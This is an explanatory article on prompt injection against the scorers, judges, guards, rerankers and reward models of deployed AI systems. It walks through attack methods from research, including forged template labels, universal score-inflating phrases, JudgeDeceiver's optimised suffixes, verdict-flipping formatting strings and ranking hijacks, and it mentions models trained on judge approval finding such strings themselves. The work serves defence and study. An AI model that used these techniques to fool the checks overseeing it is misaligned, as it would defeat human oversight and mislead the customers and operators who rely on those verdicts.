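# Prompt injection against the scorers, filters and reward models of deployed AI systems

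## What are run-time scorers, and how does untrusted text reach them?

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text into the material a language model is given to work on, and the model treats part of that text as an instruction. Most writing on the subject concerns the model that answers the user or carries out a task. Many deployed systems also use models to rank search results, screen answers before customers see them, or approve actions before software carries them out. These models are scorers. A scorer is any component that reads text or a proposed action while the system runs and returns a score, ranking or verdict that the system acts on. It has to read the material it grades, and that material often comes from strangers.

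Suppose a customer asks a home router company's support assistant how to return a faulty router. A retriever searches the company's help pages and public forum for matching passages. A slower, more accurate reranker sorts those passages by relevance. A language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the top few, and an output guard checks the draft and allows or blocks it. Anyone with a forum account can post text that these components will process.

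### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, repeating this step to produce a whole answer. The text it starts from is the prompt. A developer writes the fixed part of the prompt in advance, and a program adds the variable part at run time. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents running the model on this prompt as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's instructions, d is the data, and the double bar means concatenation. The place where the program inserts the untrusted text is the content slot.

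*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example involving a scorer. A recruiter's system uses a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the system only through a document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system.

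Older technology had the same weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the fix was a separate channel for control signals. Databases got a similar fix for SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The developer sends the query and the user's input separately, and the database never interprets the input as a command. That works because SQL has a grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, whereas a parser has no comparable way to separate commands from data in ordinary language.

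Chat models receive special tags that mark each stretch of a prompt as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web search, and are trained to give some tags more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal state keeps these roles distinct. They wrapped identical web text in different tags, trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal state which tag surrounded a token, and then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. It gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.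 The tests covered chat models and agents, but it is reasonable to infer that the results extend to rerankers and guards, since many scorers start from the same kind of model.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that training can never make the separation perfect while instructions and data pass through shared representations. If an internal vector is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, even an ideal observer who sees only that vector will guess its source wrongly at a rate of at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. Raw word vectors must overlap to some extent, because a word like "write" has the same vector wherever it appears.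 For vectors deeper in the network, which also reflect position and surrounding tags, they assume overlap without proving it, so the theorem relies on measurements like those of Ye and colleagues. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect separation, but it does not establish how often any particular model fails, and it does not apply to designs that enforce separate channels.

Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth having, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they do not form a hard security boundary.

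### What each kind of scorer reads and controls

| Scorer | Reads | Returns | Controls, in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | The question and one or more retrieved passages | A relevance score or an order | Which passages the generator receives |
| Judge | One or more answers, with grading criteria | A grade, a preference or an approval | Whether a draft is good enough to send |
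| Guard | The customer's message or the draft answer | Allow or block, sometimes with a category | Whether the text goes any further |
| Action approver | A proposed action, such as a refund, and its context | Approve or refuse | Whether software carries the action out |
| Reward model | The question and a candidate answer | A number for how good the answer is | Which of several drafts the customer sees |

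These names describe functions, and one model can serve more than one. For example, a general language model prompted to approve refunds is both a judge and an action approver.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of texts under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and R is the resulting score, ranking or selection. The definition separates X, part of which the attacker supplies, from C, which the developer supplies, but a running system usually puts both in one prompt.

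The number of candidates in that prompt also matters. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four arrangements for rerankers. A pointwise reranker scores one passage at a time, a pairwise one compares two, a listwise one returns a whole order, and a setwise one repeatedly picks the best passage from a small set. In all but the pointwise arrangement, a hostile passage shares the prompt with other passages, so it can affect how the model treats them too.

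In published prompt templates, little separates the instructions from the text being judged. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) prints a template for a reranker of text and images. The system message asks whether the document meets the requirements. The user message holds the specific instruction, the query and the document in sequence under plain labels, so no role tag separates the definition of relevance from the document. Shieldstral, a small guard that Kanwat (2026) studies in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, has a similar layout, with three plain-text fields for how strict to be, the safety question and the content.

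Scorers tend to be small because systems call them so often. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared the cost of two ways to pick the best of sixteen answers to one prompt. Using GPT-5.6, a large model, with reasoning switched on cost $0.0827. Using one reference answer from the same model and sixteen calls to Jev, a cheap scorer, cost $0.0051, with no statistically detectable loss of accuracy.

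### Written verdicts, token probabilities and trained output layers

Some scorers write their verdicts as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reprints a widely used prompt that instructs the judge to compare two answers briefly and then give a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a harm category and a numeric risk score. Sometimes the output contains no readable verdict. In Subramanian's best-of-sixteen test, this happened in 221 of 4,800 outputs from the model Claude Haiku 5.5, and the evaluation treated those answers as never top-ranked. A deployed system also needs a rule for such cases. It can either let the item through, which is called failing open, or hold it back, which is called failing closed.

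Other scorers never write anything. Qwen3-Reranker, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, describe, poses relevance as a yes-or-no question and compares how likely "yes" and "no" are as the next token. If y and n are the model's raw scores (logits) for the two words, the relevance score is

exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)).

*MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search, gives the formula in this form. Zhang and colleagues print it with probabilities in place of y and n. Taken literally, their version can only produce values between 0.27 and 0.73.

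In the third design, engineers add an output layer to the model and train it to turn the final internal vector, h, directly into a number. Many reward models work this way. The arithmetic is close to that of the yes-or-no scorer. The formula above equals σ(y − n), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and y − n is a weighted sum of the entries of h. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) gives the score of the Qwen3-VL rerankers in this form. A trained output layer learns its own weights instead of taking them from the model's vocabulary, as the yes-or-no scorer does.

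The form of a scorer's output is therefore a poor guide to whether it can take instructions, which depends on what goes into the prompt and how the model was trained to use it. Qwen3-Reranker, for example, returns only a number but accepts a custom instruction. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Of the moderation systems, ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates a policy written in its prompt, Llama Guard 3 returns a safety flag and a hazard category, WildGuard returns three yes-or-no outputs, and OpenAI's moderation service returns a score per category. Only systems with their policy in the prompt responded to extra definitions. That result concerns the operator's ability to adjust a guard and does not show that the others are safe. Kanwat's forged text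 got past Llama Guard 3, even though it has no developer-written policy to override.

Subramanian's comparison addresses output form most directly. It covered fourteen "decision models", which answer typed questions with probabilities in a single pass and write no text, and several judges that write their verdicts. The test added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers, and every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading inside the answers. The note reversed between 0% and 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the decision models and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. Among the writing judges, it reversed 0.4% to 2.3% for four large models and 77.3% for a small one, Qwen3.5-4B. Some models of each type therefore resisted the note much better than others. The test used home-made notes and a single run, so the exact percentages matter less than the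 spread.

A scorer is immune to instructions only if its input contains none and its training never taught it to follow them. Older text classifiers come close to meeting both conditions. A reward model built on an instruction-following language model may not, even if it outputs only a number.

### Instructions and learned errors

An attacker can find and exploit errors in a classifier even if it doesn't follow instructions. An adversarial example is an input that exploits an error the model learned in training, and it may be meaningless. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges checking answers to reasoning problems gave credit to responses that contained only a stock opening phrase and no reasoning. The phrase contains no instructions to the judge, and evidently gets credit because it resembles the start of a good answer.

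An injection, by contrast, is addressed to the scorer and made to look like part of its task. Many cases fall between the two. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) appended sentences to answers, claiming that the answers were safe or warning that they were dangerous. Such sentences give no orders, but they do bear on the question the scorer is answering. Kanwat's forged text also contains no command. It imitates the layout of the guard's prompt so that the guard grades a harmless sentence instead of the harmful request. Al Masoud and colleagues classify as prompt injection some phrases of a few words that a search procedure found by trial and error, which others would call adversarial examples.

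Real attacks are often hard to classify as either embedded instructions or exploits of a scorer's learned quirks. Rewording the added text doesn't reliably separate the two, because injection can also depend on surface features. In a similar test by Ye and colleagues, changing the style of forged reasoning while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The distinction still matters for defence, because telling a scorer to ignore embedded instructions does not prevent errors that involve no instruction.

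### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Kanwat's threat model fits most of the cases that matter here. The attacker controls only the text in the content slot and cannot change the scorer's weights, instructions or threshold (the score at which it switches from allow to block). The author of that text may be a user, or a third party whose web page, file or forum post the system picks up. Some researchers also study attackers who can edit the scorer's own instructions, but that is a different problem because such an attacker already has a developer's access.

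Attackers' knowledge of the scorer varies more. An attacker may know only that a scorer exists, know the wording of its prompt, be able to submit texts and see their scores, or have a copy of the model. Seeing the scores helps a great deal, because the attacker can use a program to try many variants of a text and keep those that shift the score in the desired direction.

Attackers have three aims. The first is approval, as when the support assistant's guard passes a fraudulent phone number, or an action approver allows a refund because of what a customer wrote. The second is rejection, where planted text makes the guard block a legitimate answer and the customer gets no help. The third is a higher rank, which puts a forum post ahead of the company's own returns page.

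### One forum post, stage by stage

Say the attacker writes a forum post about returning routers. It gives a fraudulent phone number and includes text aimed at the scorers.

1. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and keeps the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. This is the first scorer the post meets. In the Qwen3 design the instruction joins the query and the document goes in alone, so the post has no instructions beside it to override and must win on similarity. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that hostile text without special preparation never surfaced for natural questions across 11 document collections. A short prefix, tuned through ordinary access to the vector model, brought retrieval close to 100%.
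2. The reranker receives the post in its content slot, next to the question and the definition of relevance. Here the text can act as an instruction for the first time.
3. The generator receives the post if it ranked high enough. The generator is not a scorer, but it decides how much of the attacker's wording reaches the next stage.
4. The output guard reads the draft answer. The post enters this scorer second-hand, and only as far as the generator copied it. If the developer also gives the guard the source passages, to check the answer against them, the post enters whole.

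Extra components add entry points for untrusted text. A reward model that chooses among several drafts also reads any text the drafts quote. An action approver reads the details of a proposed refund, which may come from the post or the customer's message. Some designs keep all such text from the scorer.

### How researchers measure the attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the scorer gives the result the attacker wanted. Studies differ in which attempts they count. Kanwat counts only harmful requests that the guard flags when it is not under attack, and Subramanian counts only verdicts that were correct before the attack. Yin and colleagues attack passages the reranker had not ranked first and exclude outputs they cannot interpret.

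For a guard, a false negative is a harmful item let through and a false positive is a harmless item blocked. In Kanwat's tests without any attack, Qwen3Guard had 10.7% false negatives and 27.8% false positives, while ShieldGemma had 72.0% and 2.8%. The test set included harmless items chosen because guards tend to block them. The share of harmful items that gets through during an attack depends on the guard's false negative rate as well as the attack's success rate. If a guard misses a share m of harmful items without an attack, and an attack succeeds on a share a of the rest, the total share getting through is m + (1 − m)a. An attack with a 50% success rate would let 55% of harmful items past Qwen3Guard and 86% past ShieldGemma.

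Rankings need another measure, nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results. It divides each document's relevance grade by log₂(i + 1), where i is the document's position, adds up these values, and divides the sum by the highest sum any order could reach. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first and 0.63 when it ranks second. A hostile passage that pushes it from first to second lowers the score by 0.37, while one that overtakes only irrelevant passages leaves the score unchanged, although both count as successful attacks. Yin and colleagues found high success rates without severe losses in nDCG@10.

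Every success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may not stop an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Choosing the best attack after seeing the results, on the other hand, inflates the success rate, so Kanwat reports both the strongest of 52 attack families and one form chosen before the test.

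## How can words inside the judged text change a judge's verdict?

In the router company's support assistant, a judge model might decide whether a draft answer is accurate enough to send. The judge's prompt contains the grading instructions, the customer's question and the draft, and ends with a cue for the verdict. The software treats the next token the model predicts as the verdict.

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) contains two templates of this kind. The first is for grading news summaries from 1 to 5. It describes the task, defines the criterion, lists steps for applying it, and gives the article and the summary. It ends with the criterion's name and a colon, so that the model writes the grade next. The second template is for comparing two summaries and is much shorter. It has the article, a question asking which summary is better in some respect, and the two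 summaries, labelled A and B.

For their survey of judge security, Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 studies from 863 and sorted them mainly by whether the judge is the target of an attack, the attacker's instrument, a defence, or a means of evaluation. Attacks through the judged text belong to the first group, which ranges from plain commands to near-gibberish strings.

### From two scores to a verdict

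Many judges answer yes or no. As with the yes-or-no reranker, the probability of "yes" is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = y − n is the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no".

Suppose a draft contains a wrong phone number and the gap is −2. The probability of "yes" is about 12%, so the judge rejects the draft. If extra words in the draft raise the gap by 3, to +1, the probability rises to about 73% and the judge approves the draft, even though the phone number is still wrong.

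A shift of +3 multiplies the odds of "yes" by e³, or about 20, whatever the starting gap. That reverses a verdict at −2 but not one at −6, where the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.2% to 5%. The same words can therefore work on a borderline answer and fail on a clearly bad one, which is probably one reason success rates vary so much between test sets. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. If the system sends a draft only when "yes" has a probability of at least 90%, the gap must reach 2.2, so an attacker starting at −2 needs a shift of 4.2 instead of just over 2. However, the system then also holds back good drafts with a gap between 0 and 2.2.

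Words added to the draft can change the verdict by changing h, the network's final internal vector at the point where the verdict begins. By then, every layer has used attention to mix information from the earlier tokens, which include the grading criteria, the question and the draft, into that position. If the added words change h to h′, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" changes by w·(h′ − h), where w is the model's output weights for "yes" minus its weights for "no". Any text that moves h in the direction of w makes approval more likely, whether or not it gives a good reason to approve.

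Judges that give grades work similarly. For most of their models, Raina and colleagues calculate the grade as the average of the possible grades k, weighted by their probabilities: Σ k·P(k). Words that move 40 percentage points of probability from "3" to "5" raise the grade by 0.8.

### Commands, flattery and forged labels

The most direct way to change the verdict is to put an instruction to the judge in the judged text. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In Subramanian's comparison, a note to the evaluator hardly affected four large judges but reversed most of a small judge's correct verdicts.

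An attacker can also insert praise for the answer instead of a command. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, appended a sentence to the worse answer saying that the answer met the instruction precisely and read smoothly. Two small judges, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, then chose that answer in roughly 10% and 20% of trials. The experiment used this sentence as its example of a handwritten injection, but the sentence contains no command, so the low rates don't show that handwritten commands are weak.

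Subtler persuasion has a modest effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Appeals to consistency distorted the scores most, and combining several techniques increased the bias. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and the effect persisted when the prompt warned against it. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes a program that raises an answer's score by editing its style while keeping its meaning. The program learns which edits work from the scores the judge returns. A person reading the result would see a well-written answer and have no reason to suspect an attack.

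An attacker can also forge part of the prompt. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested this on General-Verifier, a judge that compares a student's answer with a reference answer. In the student's field, they put text that imitated the template's own labels, so the prompt appeared to contain a second reference answer that matched the student's. At least one of ten such texts fooled the judge on 32 of 100 competition problems from MATH and on 1 of 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The attack is possible because the developer's labels are ordinary text, so anyone who can write in the content slot can add more of them. Kanwat's attack on guards relies on the same weakness.

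### One phrase for any text

Raina and colleagues looked for a single short phrase that improves the score of any text. This would be more convenient for an attacker, since a cheating student could append the same phrase to every essay. They searched for phrases of up to four words on FlanT5-xl, a model with three billion parameters, using two datasets that researchers commonly use to test automatic grading. One has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and the other has 60 dialogues with six candidate replies each. They used 20% of the articles and dialogues to find the phrases and the rest to test them.

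The phrases for inflating grades are mostly rare superlatives and words of praise, and they read as nonsense. The table shows how four-word phrases affect FlanT5-xl itself. Raina and colleagues searched separately for the phrase in each entry.

| Quality under assessment | Average grade out of 5 | Average probability of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
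| Summaries, consistency with the article | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Dialogue replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Dialogue replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

The difference is even larger when measured by rank. A summary with no added phrase ranks 8.5th out of 16 on average. Adding the phrase for overall quality moved the average rank to 1.03 when the judge gave grades, but only to 7.96 when it made comparisons. The rank changed so much under grading partly because the sixteen summarising systems had similar average grades before the attack, all between 3.61 and 3.79, so an extra point puts any of them ahead of the rest.

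Attackers often don't know which model is judging them, so it matters whether the phrases also work on other models. The results are mixed. The phrase for overall summary quality raised the average grade given by Llama2-7B from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. The dialogue phrases transferred much better, especially the one for continuity. The paper's abstract describes maximum scores regardless of the text, which are the best cases for the attacker.

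### Why comparisons resisted these phrases

Raina and colleagues offer two explanations for why a judge that grades one text at a time is easier to attack than one that compares texts. To raise a single grade, the attacker needs only to find some unfamiliar kind of input that happens to produce a high score. In a comparison, the attacker has to find a phrase that works against every text it might be placed beside.

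The second explanation concerns order. Judges often favour a text because it comes first or second, so the experiment ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose two summaries are equally good, and a phrase raises the raw score of the letter A by 1 wherever the phrase appears. The attacked summary has a 73% probability of winning in position A, but only 27% in position B, where the phrase helps its rival. The average is 50%, so the phrase has no net effect. To succeed, the phrase must push the verdict towards A when the attacked summary is A and towards B when it is B.

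They tested this second explanation by dropping the reversed order. If opposing goals protected the judge, a new search with the attacked summary always in first place should have found much stronger phrases. Its best phrase brought the average rank to 6.17, compared with 6.97 for the best phrase for overall quality under both orders. A search with the attacked summary always in second place reached only 7.06. Removing the conflict made little difference, so most of the resistance must have another source, which the paper does not identify.

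### Text optimised against one judge

Shi and colleagues also attacked judges that compare answers, and succeeded about nine times in ten. Their method, JudgeDeceiver, assumes a better-informed attacker who knows the question and the judge's prompt, controls one answer, and has a copy of the judge model. The attacker does not know the competing answers or where the controlled answer will appear among them.

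Let t be the attacker's answer and δ a sequence of l tokens, T₁ to Tₗ, added to it. Let x be the rest of the judge's prompt, with stand-in competing answers from another model. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

L(δ) = α·L₁ + β·L₂ + λ·L₃,

where α, β and λ are weights, and

- L₁ = −log P(v | x, δ), where v is a complete sentence declaring the attacker's answer the best
- L₂ = −log P(o | x, δ), where o is the single token that names the attacker's answer, such as "B"
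- L₃ = exp(−(1/l) Σ log P(Tⱼ | T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁)), the perplexity of the added text, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable.

L₁ makes the judge more likely to write the whole verdict the attacker wants, in the judge's usual format. L₂ acts on the verdict token. With two candidates, it widens the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" in the attacker's favour. L₃ keeps the added text, δ, from looking too strange to a filter, though the published example still reads as broken English. The attacker sums L over every position where the answer might appear and over several sets of competing answers, so δ has to work in all of them.

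The test covered 20 questions, each with one attacked answer and 50 competitors from a range of models. Over two sets of questions, the judge OpenChat-3.5 chose the attacked answer in 88.0% and 89.2% of trials, and the judge Mistral-7B chose it in 90.8% and 93.2%. An earlier gradient-based method, designed to make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, reached about 30% and 40%.

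The methods differed more clearly when each comparison was repeated with the answers in reverse order. JudgeDeceiver won in both orders in 79% to 87% of cases. On one set of questions, the handwritten praise won 18.8% of trials with Mistral-7B but only 0.2% of cases in both orders, so nearly all its successes depended on position. Accepting only answers that won in both orders would have stopped the praise almost completely but done little against JudgeDeceiver's optimised text.

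Shi and colleagues say in the abstract of the final version that they can make the judge choose the attacked answer "no matter what other candidate responses are". In the first version, a test on one question with Mistral-7B showed a limit to this. A sequence optimised against sets of four answers won 98% to 100% of the time among two, three or four candidates, but 79% among five. Optimising against sets of five brought the rate back to 99% or more, but took more computation. The final version adds case studies on search, on choosing software tools for an agent and on producing training data, and reports that three detectors were not enough to stop the attack.

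### Grades against comparisons

The two papers reach opposite results on pairwise judges, and several differences between them could explain why. Raina and colleagues looked for phrases that would work on every text, while Shi and colleagues optimised a new sequence for each question and answer. The search method alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Raina and colleagues also tried a gradient-based search, which started from their pairwise phrase for overall quality and improved the average rank only from 7.96 to 7.88. The models also differed, and none of these experiments tested JudgeDeceiver's attack on the same judge in both formats.

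Other evidence counts against treating comparison as a defence in itself. Subramanian's small judge was comparing two answers when the note misled it, and the persuasion techniques in *Can You Trick the Grader?* worked on pairwise judges too. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the advice from Raina and colleagues to prefer comparisons. Comparing answers made it much harder to find one phrase that works everywhere. It offers little protection from someone who can use a copy of the judge to tailor text to the question, or from a plain instruction if the judge tends to follow such instructions.

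Comparing texts also takes more calls to the judge than grading them. Ranking 16 texts takes 16 calls if the judge grades each one and 240 if it compares every pair in both orders. A support assistant with a single draft would have to generate a second one for comparison.

### Attacking the decision or the reasoning

Some judges write a justification before their verdict. If x is the prompt, r a possible justification and v the verdict, then

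P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r),

where the sum runs over all possible justifications. Hostile text in x can affect both factors. It can make a favourable justification more likely, or it can push the verdict directly, whatever the justification says.

A 2025 study tested two attacks that append optimised text to the attacker's answer. The Comparative Undermining Attack targets the judge's final decision, and the Justification Manipulation Attack targets the reasoning that the judge generates. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, reports the results in its vulnerability catalogue entry *LLM Judge Prompt Injection*. On two judges with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, it gives success rates of over 30% for the first attack and 15% to 17% for the second.

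The second attack probably has a lower rate because the attacker has to steer a longer piece of text and then rely on the verdict to follow from it. This doesn't show that a written justification protects the judge, since the attacker can use the stronger method. A manipulated justification may also be harder for people auditing the judge's decisions to catch, because the explanation will agree with the verdict, whereas an attack on the decision alone can leave reasoning that contradicts it.

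### Formatting tokens and ordinary words

AdvJudge-Zero, a method by Li and colleagues, finds short strings that can turn a judge's "no" into a "yes" without containing an argument or an instruction. It collects strings to which a model assigns a high probability at the start of an answer, then keeps those that change the verdict. Many consist of formatting, such as heading marks, labels for a reference answer, or the special markers that separate speakers in a chat. Others are everyday words. The paper was first posted in December 2025 and has since been revised. It mainly addresses the risk that a model trained on a judge's approval may discover such strings by itself, but an outside author could use them just as well.

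The judges in this test read a question, a response and a reference answer, then decided whether the response was correct. Li and colleagues replaced the entire response with one of their strings and counted a false positive when the judge approved it. They counted a problem as vulnerable if any string in the pool produced a false positive. The table gives the range over four sets of reasoning problems for six general-purpose judges, alongside the result for ten hand-picked strings from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

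| Judge | Ten hand-picked strings | Full pool from AdvJudge-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83–98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14–93% | 79–100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 79–98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–99% | 69–100% |
| gemma-3-4b | 42–92% | 99–100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33–99% | 93–100% |

The pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of problems in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and problem set. These figures are an upper bound, partly because the pool is large. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH problems, it held 936 strings, which together fooled the judge on 99.85% of problems. The single most effective string worked on 32.7%, and the top ten together worked on 61.5%. The ten hand-picked strings reached 68.0% on the same judge and problems, so the automatic search had no advantage there at equal size. An attacker who gets only one attempt should expect a rate closer to that of a single string, which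 had a median of 30.3% over nearly all the combinations.

The other reason is that a real attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer approved, so that answer has to stay in place. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong answer, the success rate was 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. It was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on a Llama model. Two other specialised judges, Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM, approved none of these answers. Even these rates count an attack as successful if any string in a large pool works.

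Li and colleagues argue that a short string can flip the verdict because the verdict is shallow, "one linear readout" of one internal state. They write the gap in reverse, as F = n − y, so a negative F means approval. The formula is correct, and in 2,200 test prompts the first token the judge generated always settled the verdict. But every next-token prediction in models of this type has that form, including those of judges that resist the strings. Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM stayed between 2% and 11% even when a string replaced the whole response. The difference between weak and strong judges must therefore lie in how the network computes h, not in the final step.

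The geometric evidence doesn't settle the question either. In three models, the average change that successful strings produced in h pointed slightly in the direction of w. The cosine was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, which is more alignment than chance would produce. However, a string can turn "no" into "yes" only if it moves h at least partly in the direction of w, so an analysis of only successful strings is bound to find some alignment. Li and colleagues call the result descriptive, not causal.

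When every string containing a special symbol, a speaker marker, an answer label or a verdict word was removed, Omni-Judge's false-positive rate on strings found on other model families fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Its problem was therefore almost entirely formatting that a program could strip out beforehand. The rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. That judge also approved a single casual word of assent in place of an answer on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the set, so removing special characters from its input cannot fix it.

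### How far fine-tuning repaired the judges

Li and colleagues then trained each judge on the strings by adjusting a small set of added weights. Each judge had 10,000 training examples, half of them correct answers to approve and half hostile strings or wrong answers to reject. The training strings came from models of the judge's own family, such as Llama or Qwen, and the important test used strings from other families.

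The repair worked well on Qwen3-30B. Its false-positive rate on unseen strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and it still approved 99.9% of correct answers. The same training worked less well on Omni-Judge. Its false-positive rate fell from 99.1% to zero on strings it had trained on, but was 32.3% on unseen strings, slightly higher than the 30.4% without the repair. Omni-Judge had learned to reject the particular strings in its training set. Most of those strings belonged to a few types, and nearly all the failures on one set of problems came from a type of answer label missing from the training set.

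Sorting the strings into nine types by their visible form and weighting each type equally in training lowered the rate on unseen strings to 10.0%. The variety of the training strings mattered more than their number. With ten strings spread over the nine types, the rate was 4.0%. With fifty, most of the additional strings came from just two types, and the repaired judge accepted a hostile string on 99.9% of problems, far worse than with no repair. A developer without a separate set of hostile strings would not have noticed this failure. With five strings the rate was 1.3%, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact values may not be stable.

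A new search on two other models, with a different random seed, produced 3,954 strings that the first search had not found. The repaired Omni-Judge approved at least one of them on 12.3% of problems. The rate for the repaired Qwen3-30B rose from 0.4% to 10.3%, which suggests that the first test had understated its vulnerability.

Finally, Li and colleagues ran their search on the repaired judges themselves, as an attacker with a copy of them might. None of 50 candidate strings worked on Omni-Judge, and none of 807 worked on Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, because a similar search before any repair had found only 35 genuine attacks, each effective on a single problem. The Qwen3-30B result is better evidence, since the original search had succeeded against that judge on every problem, but it still covers only strings to which the judge assigns high probability. The test did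 not include an attacker using optimisation like JudgeDeceiver's, which could search beyond those strings.

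## How does a document get itself ranked first?

In the router example, the retriever has selected the fraudulent forum post, which competes with the company's own returns page for a place near the top. The reranker's design determines which other passages appear in the same prompt as the post and what the model has to write. Both affect how easily the post can outrank the returns page.

The schemes that compare passages differ in how many model calls they need. Pairwise ranking of 100 passages takes 4,950 calls if the model compares every pair once, or twice that if it sees each pair in both orders. Listwise ranking, which puts all the candidates in one prompt, takes far fewer calls, but the model has to write a long answer in an exact format. Setwise ranking is a compromise in which the model picks from small sets, often of four passages, and a sorting algorithm builds the order from those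 picks.

A cross-encoder, an older type of reranker, reads the question and one passage together and returns a score. MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, has 33 million parameters, while some language models used for ranking have 70 billion. Engineers train cross-encoders only to score passages, using questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages. Cross-encoders never learn to follow instructions, so an order to rank a passage first is just off-topic text that may lower the passage's score. Attackers can still exploit their other weaknesses with ordinary words.

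### Changing the task or the standard of relevance

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of instruction that an attacker can add to a passage. In decision objective hijacking, the attacker tells the model to stop judging relevance and instead name the passage with a feature that only their own passage has. In criteria hijacking, the attacker keeps the task but redefines relevance so that this feature outweighs everything else.

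Task hijacking requires some knowledge of the system, because the new task has to produce an answer in the form the software expects, such as a single letter. Criteria hijacking works without that knowledge because the model still ranks in its usual format, so Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat. They think both attacks work because the model doesn't separate the passage from the instructions around it and drops its original criteria when it meets conflicting ones. Their experiments don't measure these two failures separately.

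Yin and colleagues repeated and extended this work in a paper for SIGIR 2026, an information retrieval conference. They used web search questions from two public test collections, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, in which human assessors have graded passages for relevance. In each trial, the model first ranked two or four clean passages. The researchers then added the injected text to a passage that the model had not ranked first, and the attack succeeded if the model now ranked that passage first. They ran 4,096 trials per collection for each combination of model, ranking scheme and attack. The table gives success rates on the 2019 questions with the injected text at the end of the passage.

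| Model | Pairwise, task | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, task | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 98% | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 92% | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
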